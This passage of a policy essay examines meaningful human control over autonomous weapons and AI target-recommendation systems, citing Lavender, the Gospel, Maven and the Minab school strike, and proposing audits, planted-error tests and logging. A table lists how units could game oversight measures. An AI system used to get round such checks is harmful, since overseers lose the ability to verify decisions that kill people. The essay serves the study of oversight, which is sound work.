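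Under the new text, a drone that starts choosing targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it no longer qualifies for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Unless another exemption applies, senior officials must approve it, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that requirement in cases of urgent military need. The department has replaced a ban on this kind of drone with a requirement to seek permission. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop.

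## Applying the standard to AI systems that recommend targets

A targeting decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. A person can approve every strike and still have very little to decide. Before she sees a proposal, the software has selected one building out of thousands, and it shows her the facts that led to that selection. Her superiors may expect her to clear hundreds of proposals a day. If she refuses only those that look plainly wrong, most of the selection has happened before she is involved.

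### Outside the Geneva definition

Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target on their own. Suppose a program finds a rocket launcher in satellite pictures, ranks it first and sends the coordinates to a planner, who approves a strike by a piloted aircraft. The program has identified the target and arguably selected it. But it cannot engage the target without the planner and the pilot, so the paragraph does not apply, however long the planner took to decide.

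The boundary is less clear when one program handles the whole sequence. Maven, an American system, began by sorting drone footage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in March 2026 that commanders could use it to identify a target and choose how to attack it by clicking on one screen, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If an army linked such a program to uncrewed weapons and made the click optional, the combination would be capable of all three functions. On the chair's reading of the paragraph, it would then probably count as an autonomous weapon, even while commanders continued to click.

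The United States and Russia reportedly had the clause on human review of AI-identified targets removed on the last day. It might have narrowed the gap, but the text was about autonomous weapons, so the clause might not have applied to software that passes targets to pilots.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known allegations concern two Israeli programs. Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", proposes buildings and other objects as targets, while Lavender proposes people. The main account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, an investigation published in 2024 by +972 Magazine, a left-wing Israeli outlet, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023, and he identifies them only by initials.

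According to the officers, engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred and judged 90% of the markings correct. The officers say that from then on, the army let them treat a marking as an order when the person was a junior militant.

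The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They described their procedures in a statement (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026) and also replied to the Guardian. Their version differs from this account on nearly every point that matters for human control.

| Question | Abraham's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that scores people on how likely they are to be militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence and predicts nothing |
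| What does a marking allow? | For junior militants, a strike, subject to a check on civilian harm | Nothing by itself; it cannot be the sole basis for a target |
| What does the reviewer do? | Spends about 20 seconds checking that the person is male | Examines the intelligence independently; a second officer then approves |
| How do officers weigh civilian harm? | In the first weeks, against a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant | Individually, for each strike |

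An officer called B. said that he listened for a male voice, because Hamas's military wing has no women. That check would reveal the mistake if Lavender had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male civil defence worker, a militant's male cousin or a man using a phone that once belonged to a militant. B. said phones that had changed hands caused most of the errors.

The 10% error rate is also uncertain. If it held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But B. said that when targets ran short, the army lowered the score needed to mark someone as a target, and the program then began marking police officers and civil defence staff. A sample that staff checked at one threshold cannot establish the error rate at a lower one.

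The Gospel had a related problem with its training data. According to an after-action report on the 2021 Gaza war, cited in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military had not kept data on the many possible targets that analysts had discarded. The program therefore had plenty of examples of targets but few of things that only resembled them. Blaise Misztal, whose group wrote the report, hoped the military had since fixed this.

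Outsiders cannot verify either account because the officers are anonymous and the IDF statement includes no review times or figures on how often analysts reject a proposal. Abraham's sources also disagree about timing. Some say the army approved the shortcut about two weeks into the war, while another says the mass strikes on junior militants took place only in the first week or two.

The IDF told the Guardian that they use no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Yet in 2023 an officer whom Abraham calls "Col. Yoav", head of a data science centre in Israeli military intelligence, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a tool that finds people who resemble known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the decisions. This independent evidence makes the officers' description of the software more believable,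 but it doesn't cover how long anyone spent on a review.

Both accounts could be partly true if the IDF are describing their rules and the officers are describing what people did under pressure. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, finds that the two partly agree and asks whether analysts vetted each proposal before it went to the staff who carry out strikes. In the IDF's account, Habsora works rather like a search engine and analysts deliberate, which Sharkey's guidelines would accept. In the officers' account, a person merely approves what software has selected, which is Sharkey's unacceptable level 3. The Economist's *AI and Gaza* goes further and suggests that killing by rote, with people only ostensibly in control, seems to have happened.

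### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

The Washington Post reported that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped identify nearly 1,000 targets on that first day. The Post relied on people familiar with Maven, the system into which engineers had built Claude, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Decoder, also citing the Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them.

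Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes that Claude itself recommended targets. Drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, it describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and makes the system easier to use. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the Post's sources were describing Maven with Claude inside it. Claude's exact role also matters less with time. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic's technology days before, in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and by September it was about to move its classified AI work to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Maven has more than 100,000 users, according to the headline of Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

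Officials have described human review only in general terms, without giving the number of reviewers, the time they had or the share of proposals they turned down. Defense One reports that American policy requires people to select all targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Klare writes only that officers "supposedly review every target".

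### The school in Minab

More is known about the review of one target. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The account below comes mostly from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, as summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

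The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls had separated the two for about a decade, and satellite pictures showed bright paint and a football field. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Planners ran the listing through Maven with many others, and the school was among the targets it recommended for the first day.

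Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders then took part in several reviews of the target, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Because all five groups relied on the same wrong record, together they gave little more protection than one of them would have.

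Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in them, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. These staff therefore appear to have relied on a check that nobody had agreed to provide. This resembles the omission errors that psychologists find in cockpits.

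How much Maven contributed is still disputed. Officials told the New York Times in March that human error was the likelier cause, and an outdated record could also have misled planners using paper maps. Defense One argues that Maven let staff move from a proposed target to an approved one faster than they could validate the steps in between. Staff cuts had also removed a possible safeguard by shrinking Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, and the rules did not require such a review.

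According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission held that the Americans had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

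### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

The number of reviewers an army needs depends on how many targets it has, how long a review takes and how long each reviewer works:

reviewers = targets × hours per target / hours each reviewer works

Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours, so finishing within 24 hours would require 21 people working without a break. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under six hours.

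The 24-hour figure is too strict for Iran, because officials said staff assessed the targets over several days before the war. The last column of the table therefore assumes four days of eight-hour shifts.

| Time per target | Total for 1,000 targets | People working 24 hours without a break | People working four eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 | 3 |
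| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 | 16 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 84 | 63 |

Sixteen reviewers is very few for an organisation in which more than 100,000 people use Maven. If five specialists each spent half an hour on every target, the army would need 79 reviewers. The true workload may have been larger, since reviewers must also examine the proposals they reject, or smaller, since planners had probably studied some Iranian bases for years. Either way, if an army cannot spare half an hour to review a target it has planned in advance, that is usually because it has chosen to have too few reviewers or too many targets.

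The army could have spent half an hour building a case against each of the 37,000 people marked in Gaza if it had struck more slowly or assigned more analysts, although one of Abraham's sources said that in war there is no time to do this for every target. The work would have taken 18,500 hours, or 23 days for 100 analysts working eight hours a day. The drawback is that some of the militants on the list would have gone on fighting in the meantime.

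Extra time helps only if reviewers can use it to learn something new. A reviewer who spent half an hour in the main database would still have found the Minab school listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but five minutes with a recent satellite photograph might have revealed the football field.

### What a reviewer would need

A rule that "a human reviews every target" doesn't specify what the reviewer has and does, and a useful standard would have to. She needs evidence that could be right when the software's evidence is wrong. The IDF require analysts to examine the sources behind a Habsora suggestion, and additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". Checking the original sources would show errors in how the software processed them, but the reviewer would need a separate source, such as a new photograph of the site, to discover that an original source was out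 of date.

A minimum review time per target would be a crude requirement, because a well-known missile base needs less checking than a house. A commander could instead limit how many proposed targets each reviewer handles in a shift, so that the number of reviewers caps the number of strikes. The limit would need an exception for emergencies. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets isn't the same as rushing when under attack, especially if the operation is one of choice.

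A reviewer must also be able to refuse a target without being punished. Formal permission to refuse does little if her superiors shout at officers to bring them more targets, as B. described. An army could stop setting quotas for approvals and protect reviewers whose refusals turn out to be mistaken. It should also keep a record of refusals, because engineers need them as training examples, which the Gospel lacked in 2021. The record would also show when a reviewer has refused nothing in a thousand cases, which may mean she has stopped examining them. Checking a sample of her past approvals would help to tell whether she has.

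Finally, somebody has to recheck the target shortly before the strike. Abraham's sources describe a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. Sometimes the army bombed the house when he was not there, because nobody had verified the alert in real time. At Minab the evidence was too old, and a rule against approving targets on imagery more than, say, a month old could have stopped the strike. After the attack, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence for signs that a target is not valid. These should catch some errors, provided that reviewers do not check less carefully when the functions find no problems.

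The Pentagon probably could not put such a standard into practice quickly. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials about ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

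### New rules, existing law or better tools

Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that five academics, including Jessica Dorsey and Elke Schwarz, argue that the safety, ethical and legal bar for AI in conflict should be much higher. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Mako and Al-Thani warn, citing the reports from Gaza, that "appropriate" human judgement can become nominal when there are many targets. They call for minimum review protocols, more explainable systems and stricter control of high-risk functions.

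Widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that recommends targets might also bring in almost any program that contributes to targeting, including an ordinary map database. A rule about review avoids this problem because it binds the people who approve strikes, whatever software they use. It would also have applied at Minab if the planners had found the school in paper records.

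The Minab findings give some support to the American view that existing law is enough. The UN mission concluded, without any rule about software, that the Americans had not done enough to verify the target. But it did so after the strike, and about a site whose civilian use was visible from space. The law gives a commander much less help in deciding beforehand whether 20 seconds, or five minutes, of checking is all that is feasible. In the Geneva talks, the ICRC has said that a text on autonomous weapons should clarify how existing rules apply and add specific measures. Software that recommends targets needs the same.

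Defenders of the software say it can improve precautions. The IDF say their tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors, and B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts' decisions far more accurate by combining many reports on one target. It says automation bias, pressure for quantity and fatigue among analysts probably combined to cause the hurried reviews that journalists have described.

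Whether the software improves precautions depends on what an army does with the time it saves. Suppose an analyst used to spend three hours collecting records on a target and half an hour judging them, and software cuts the collecting to ten minutes. If she now spends an hour judging, twice as long as before, she still gets through three times as many targets. If she spends 20 seconds, she gets through about twenty times as many. According to Abraham's sources, the army's practice in Gaza was close to the second case.

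## Measuring, recording and auditing human control

When a reviewer approves a correct target proposed by software, an inspector watching her cannot tell whether she checked it or approved it out of habit. Careful and careless reviewers decide differently only when the software is wrong. If the software is usually right, the inspector will see few such cases and may not recognise them. He can look for signs of care in the records, or plant wrong proposals and count how many she refuses.

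Research cannot settle in advance whether a person will catch a machine's errors. People caught them in some studies and missed them in others, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the results as mixed overall.

### Five measures and how they fail

| Measure | What it can expose | How it misleads | How a unit could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Approvals too fast for any check | A few seconds may be enough for a base that planners studied for months | Leave each case open for five minutes |
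| Share of proposals rejected | A reviewer who refuses nothing | The share depends on how often the software is wrong | Refuse a few at random |
| Information opened before approval | Approvals without a look at the evidence | Every file may repeat the same outdated record | Click through all the files |
| Share of planted errors caught | A reviewer who approves wrong proposals | People try harder when they know it is a test | Plant errors that anyone would notice |
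| Correct prediction of the weapon's behaviour | A commander who does not know her weapon | Easy cases produce high scores | Rehearse the test cases |

Records of how long a reviewer took and which files she opened are useful mainly as evidence that control was lacking. A reviewer who approved an unfamiliar target after two seconds with no file open almost certainly did not review it. Spending five minutes with every file open does not show that she did, since her attention may have been elsewhere. *Meaningful Human Command* treats enough time to take in the information and decide as a condition of control, but a reviewer who has that time may not use it.

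When a commander launches an autonomous weapon, nobody approves individual targets, so an inspector has to test what the commander knows about the weapon instead. The inspector could show her recordings of 100 trucks, ask which ones the weapon would attack, and then run its software on the same recordings. If the weapon would attack only five, a commander who answered "none" would be right about 95 of the trucks without identifying any of the targets. The inspector should therefore score her answers on those five separately, and include cases in which the software is known to make mistakes.

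The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva group in March 2026 that users' functional understanding of a weapon is a key component of control. Policy analyst Owen Daniels of Georgetown University says that control requires a robust understanding of a system's operating boundaries, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). If the weapon has a radio link, an inspector can order unannounced aborts during exercises and count how many take effect before impact.

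### What one reviewer adds

Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. The reviewer rejects 20% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. She therefore rejects 20 wrong proposals and 18 correct ones, and approves the other 962, of which 80 are wrong.

share of approved targets that are wrong = 80 / (80 + 882) = 8.3%

Without any review, the share of wrong targets would be 10%. If she caught 80% of the errors instead, she would approve 20 wrong targets and 882 correct ones, and the share would fall to about 2.2%. In both cases the army could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike.

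The weaker reviewer's 38 rejections don't prove that she thinks for herself, though a supervisor might take them that way. Someone who rejected 38 proposals at random would refuse about 4 wrong ones and 34 correct ones, and 10% of the approved targets would still be wrong.

Battlefield records alone cannot show how well a reviewer catches the software's errors. If she rejects 2% of correct proposals, a log with 38 rejections in 1,000 fits two very different cases. The software could be wrong 10% of the time and she could catch 20% of the errors, which would make 8.3% of the approved targets wrong. Or the software could be wrong 2.3% of the time and she could catch 80% of the errors, which would make about 0.5% of the approved targets wrong.

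To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out which proposals were wrong. Armies have little reason to investigate targets they decided not to strike. A strike may destroy the evidence about an approved target, and the analysts who assess the damage may rely on the same record that misled the reviewer. The error at Minab became public because the missiles hit a school, but a mistaken strike on a single pick-up truck might never become known.

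A second team with separate evidence could re-examine some of the approvals. In a random sample of 100, it would expect to find about eight wrong targets in the first case and one or none in the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with civil systems, recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. The team's findings depend on the quality of its evidence, so the team should include people who can order a new photograph or question a witness.

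### Planting errors

In an exercise, the inspector knows which proposals are wrong. He could mix 50 wrong proposals with 450 correct ones. If the reviewer rejects 10 of the 50, the estimated catch rate is 20%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. If she rejects 40, the plausible range is 67% to 89%. So 50 planted errors are enough to distinguish the two reviewers above, but not to rank two similar ones. Even if she caught all 50, she might still miss up to about 6% of wrong proposals, by the 3/*n* rule for clean test records.

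The correct proposals matter too, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error.

The planted errors have to resemble the ones the software makes in the field, such as labelling tractors as armoured vehicles. Some should come from outdated records, with a recent photograph available to any reviewer who asks for it. An inspector who plants only wrong labels won't learn whether reviewers could have caught an error like the one at Minab.

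The proportion of errors is harder to choose. A reviewer who finds an error in one proposal out of ten will probably trust the software less than one who finds an error in one out of a hundred, so the exercise may overestimate how many errors she would catch in the field. If the inspector lowers the share to 1%, he needs 5,000 proposals to include 50 errors, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes almost 42 hours. He could more practically divide the proposals among a unit and estimate its average catch rate instead of scoring each person.

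Airport security can test screeners during ordinary work by using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An army could insert false targets among the real ones shown to a crew, but a false target that went undetected could lead to a real strike. Replaying past target proposals to a crew on a quiet shift would be safer, though the crew would know that nothing depended on its answers.

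### Proposals for scoring control

Some researchers want to combine several measures into a score. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) does this for cyber operations. The score covers how well a state understands a system, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards:

score = 0.25 × understand + 0.25 × predict + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

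The formula adds up scores for five factors, including override and time. For override, an operator who can always abort gets 1, one whose abort channel may be unavailable gets 0.5, and one with no means of aborting gets 0. A system with full marks for everything except time, and zero for time, would score 0.90. But an operator who has no time to abort cannot use the override, so a zero for time ought to cancel the marks for override. An inspector would do better to set a minimum for each factor than to add up the scores.

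The weights are only illustrative, since the researchers found no published study of how much each of the five headings should count. They cite Verdiesen and Dignum, who asked panels from the military, foreign policy, NGOs and industry which values matter most in using autonomous weapons. The panels most consistently chose human oversight, predictability and accountability, which supports the choice of headings but not the weights.

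*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) takes a different approach, using information theory to measure how much the person changes the outcome. Roughly, a person's share of responsibility is the proportion of the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once the machine's output is known. Her share is zero if she always follows the machine, and 100% if its output doesn't help predict her decision. The model implies that people often have a small share even when they formally perform major functions.

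*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested the model in laboratory experiments where participants classified items with the help of automated systems of different quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants contributed and with how responsible they felt. These results are encouraging, but the classification task did not involve a commander, an enemy or a quota.

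A reviewer can also score well on this measure without improving decisions. The reviewer who refuses 38 proposals at random has more influence on the outcome than one who agrees with software that is always right. Scores for freedom to intervene have a similar weakness. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites research in which, for certain tasks, people and software together decided more accurately when the person could choose only from a set of answers that the software proposed. An inspector who looked only at the person's freedom would give that arrangement a lower score. The catch rate and the rate of mistaken rejections avoid this problem because they measure whether the reviewer improves the decisions.

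### What the records must contain

An investigator who wants to know why a drone hit a tractor needs records from several stages of the attack.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Software version, target library and date of the last review | Did testers and lawyers examine this version? |
| Target profile, area, duration and limit on strikes, with any changes | What did the commander authorise? |
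| Sensor data before and during the attack | What could the software and the operator detect? |
| Screen contents, files opened and the time of each action | What did the operator look at before she approved? |
| Names and times for every launch, approval, veto and abort | Who decided, and when? |
| Reasons for approvals as well as refusals | What did the operator think she was attacking? |
| Overrides, including attempts that failed | Could anyone intervene? |

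Screen recordings are more reliable than testimony, since pilots in simulated flights remembered indications that had never appeared. Reasons for approvals are recorded less often than reasons for refusals, but investigators need them after a bad strike. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends recording both. Operators would soon choose from a menu of standard reasons automatically, whereas it is harder to write a sentence about what they saw without looking.

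The version matters legally as well as technically. The Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, quotes Directive 3000.09, which requires a new senior review for a variant of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those approved. Applying that rule requires knowing which version a unit is using. The toolkit also calls for continuous monitoring, routine audits, a store of incident records and a matrix for tracing a system's requirements.

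Small attack drones are hard to audit because they destroy their own recorders. If jamming cuts the link for the last 500 metres, the final video is lost. The launch station can still store the software version, the mission limits and the object that the operator marked. International rules may offer little help, since the September 2026 Geneva text reportedly no longer refers to traceability or explainability.

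### The GAO review of October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its policy on responsible AI. The policy consists mainly of six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, which cover areas such as testing and governance, and a 2022 plan that divides the work into 64 tasks. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each.

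EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025. Four projects had no requirements that matched the tenets, three might go unmonitored in service, and officials on six had identified operational risks. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

The central office had few people to help them. Seven of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division were vacant, and officials doubted that the division would fill them during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished. The council where the services share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter. Military Times reports that officials in four of the ten organisations told GAO they had run into problems in that period that collaboration could have eased.

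The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and deal with the staffing, but GAO told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Defense Secretary Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than imperfect alignment.

Ten projects are a small sample for a department that had counted 378 uses of AI by February and thought the true number was probably higher. The survey also covered guidance and plans, which reveal little about how people review targets. A project could satisfy every tenet on paper and still employ a reviewer who catches only 20% of the errors. The findings are better evidence of the Pentagon's capacity to audit itself, since a three-person office could hardly run planted-error exercises for all 378 uses.

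Congress could require some of these checks. *S. 4697* (2026), a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### Secrecy, outside checks and workload

Armed forces have good reasons to keep attack records secret, because the records reveal what sensors can detect, which places staff are watching and how to fool the software. But secrecy does not rule out independent auditors. In 2022 GAO completed a sensitive report on the Pentagon's management of AI and then published a version without the information the department considered sensitive. Auditors with security clearance could likewise read complete logs and publish only totals, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught across a whole service. Even that figure might interest an enemy, so the auditors might have to publish it late.

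Secrecy can also obstruct a military's own checks. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the GAO report, says that the Marine Corps could not use the Pentagon's responsible AI tools on classified systems. The Air Force complained that suppliers were not transparent about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models. A foreign inspector is unlikely to be able to examine software that the buyer cannot.

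Foreign governments also struggle to verify human control because they cannot count software as they count missiles. A satellite can photograph missile silos but cannot show whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack, and an army could change that setting an hour after inspectors left. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy in 2013. An army would keep the full record of each attack secret but hand over a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record and that nobody can use to reconstruct it. If investigators later demanded the record, they could use the hash to check that it was the original.

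The hash would expose later tampering, but it could not prove that the record was true when the army made it, or that the army had recorded every attack. Investigators could compare the list of hashes with known strikes and ask about any strike without a hash. For weapons the army had not declared, they would still depend on captured drones, witnesses and defectors.

Commanders may object that their units have no time for this. Software can store versions, times, files and screen contents without any work by the operator, and a crew defending a ship with 19 seconds to decide should not have to type anything. Written reasons take time. At 30 seconds each, the 962 approvals in the example would need about eight hours. Re-examining 5% of them for an hour each would take a specialist another 48 hours. An army that can have five specialists work on a target before a strike can probably spare the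 time, but a front-line drone team of three cannot, and would need somebody at headquarters to review its recordings.

Soldiers who expect a prosecutor to read the log may also write whatever protects them. Air forces deal with a similar problem by separating safety investigations from disciplinary ones, so that crews can admit mistakes. An army could likewise use the results of planted-error exercises only for training and staffing. It could not reasonably restrict records of real strikes in the same way, because victims' families and courts need them to find out who was responsible.

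## Whether the standard is coherent and useful

An inspector can grade a unit's control over its weapons only if people agree on what counts as control. Some critics say there is no such agreement, and others say control is the wrong thing to grade.

### One phrase, several meanings

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Rebecca Crootof (2016) shows that the phrase won broad support without any agreement on what it requires. Three governments could all promise meaningful human control and mean different things. One could require a person to approve everything the weapon does, another could require a person who can watch and veto, and a third could consider that its engineers exercised control when they wrote the software. Crootof cites a report that an American delegate implied the third reading in Geneva in 2014.

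The ambiguity goes back to the campaign group Article 36's original 2013 paper. Masoud Zamani, who teaches international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that Article 36 first asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, then a page later asked it not to develop weapons that could attack without such control. The phrase was thus applied both to how people use weapons and to which weapons may exist. *The many meanings of meaningful human control* outlines several meanings for each word in the phrase.

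Longer definitions mostly move the dispute to the words they use. Horowitz and Scharre propose that control means operators make informed decisions with sufficient information, but Crootof expects states would then argue about "informed" and "sufficient" instead.

Crootof thinks that vagueness can be a strength. States often agree on a broad principle first and work out its content later. For example, they agreed on a right to life, although they disagree about abortion and capital punishment. Weapons law already has two similarly loose rules, which ban weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both are clear in extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement in between. She would add a rule against weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and let states work out the details through practice.

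Her condition is an "interpretive floor", meaning that nobody may read the new standard in a way that weakens distinction, proportionality or precautions. She would also reject any definition that puts control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians.

This floor stops the standard from doing harm, but it does not set a minimum amount of control. The third government could still call its software "control" without breaching the floor, as long as its weapons complied with the existing rules. One of Crootof's own examples also suggests that vague rules are not enough on their own. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already unlawful because they were indiscriminate, and the United States answered that self-disabling mines were not indiscriminate. A specific ban settled the argument in 1997, but only for the states that joined it.

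The looseness of the phrase kept states in Geneva talking, but in September 2025 they were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Campaigners seem to have accepted that the phrase is not enough on its own. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) treats limits on duration, area, scale and number of engagements as key to ensuring meaningful human control. If the instrument states are now developing contains such limits, the vagueness of the phrase will matter much less.

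### A torpedo, a ship's gun and a loitering munition

A government that settles on one meaning still has to decide how much control is enough. Sharkey's group set a strict threshold in 2014, requiring at least full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a quick means of stopping the attack.

Three test cases for the standard are a homing torpedo, a ship's gun in automatic mode and a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy. A helicopter crew detects a submarine and drops the torpedo, which circles, listens for the submarine and steers towards it. The crew cannot call the torpedo back.

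| Weapon | Strict reading: the three conditions of 2014 | Loose reading: a person launches a tested weapon | Middle reading: the user can foresee what it might hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | Fails, because the crew cannot watch the target area or stop the attack | Passes | Passes, unless a friendly or neutral submarine may be near |
| Ship's gun | Fails, because the crew has no time to deliberate | Passes | Passes at sea, if the crew knows when aircraft are due |
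| Loitering munition | Fails, because nobody sees the target or can stop the attack | Passes | Passes over empty desert, fails beside a town |

The strict reading rules out all three, although navies have used homing torpedoes since 1943. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) object that people have attacked without a live view of the target since at least the catapult, and that nobody can stop a rock after throwing it. Crootof adds that insisting too much on control could lead to more deaths. A precision-guided munition often puts a commander's own side at less risk than a piloted bomber does, and it needs less explosive to destroy the target, which also protects nearby civilians.

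The loose reading permits everything in the table, and would also permit the gun that fires at anyone who comes within 300 metres of a trench. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) similarly criticise a Dutch proposal for leaving a weapon's autonomy unrestrained after deployment, even among civilians. They also reject a single protocol for all weapons, since milder control may be enough for some defensive systems.

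Only the middle reading, which resembles the ICRC's position, separates the cases that most people would want to separate. Compliance with it is hard to verify, however, because the same loitering munition can pass in one place and fail in another. An inspector learns little from examining the munition and must find out where and for how long the commander used it. People will also disagree about how much the commander has to foresee. The threshold objection is therefore decisive against one fixed level of control for all weapons, but much weaker against a test of foreseeable effects.

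Supporters could avoid part of the problem by applying the standard only to autonomous weapons. On the Geneva chair's reading, the torpedo is probably not an autonomous weapon when the crew drops it on a particular submarine, but it would be if an anchored mine released it at whatever submarine came by. However, Article 36 insists that states must not permit any weapon or practice that lacks meaningful human control, so the standard would apply to the torpedo in both cases.

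### Whether the law already requires it

The American delegation argues that IHL already demands human judgement where it matters. In their Lieber Institute article, Mako and Al-Thani report that Americans also worry that too much emphasis on technical control over machines can obscure the rule that commanders and operators are accountable. On this view, control is a means of complying with the law. If an attack spares civilians as the law requires, it should not matter how much control anyone had, and a separate duty of control might forbid a lawful attack for no benefit.

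The usual reply is that the law was written on the assumption that a human makes the decision. Its duties bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When diplomats wrote that phrase in the 1970s, a person usually chose the target, so they had little reason to add that a person must. Mines were the main exception, and states later wrote special rules for them. Autonomous weapons can choose targets themselves, so the assumption no longer holds. Cook takes a middle position in *Taming Killer Robots*, accepting that autonomous weapons do not inherently violate the law of war, but considering them a fundamental departure from earlier weapons and recommending that a requirement of meaningful human control be added.

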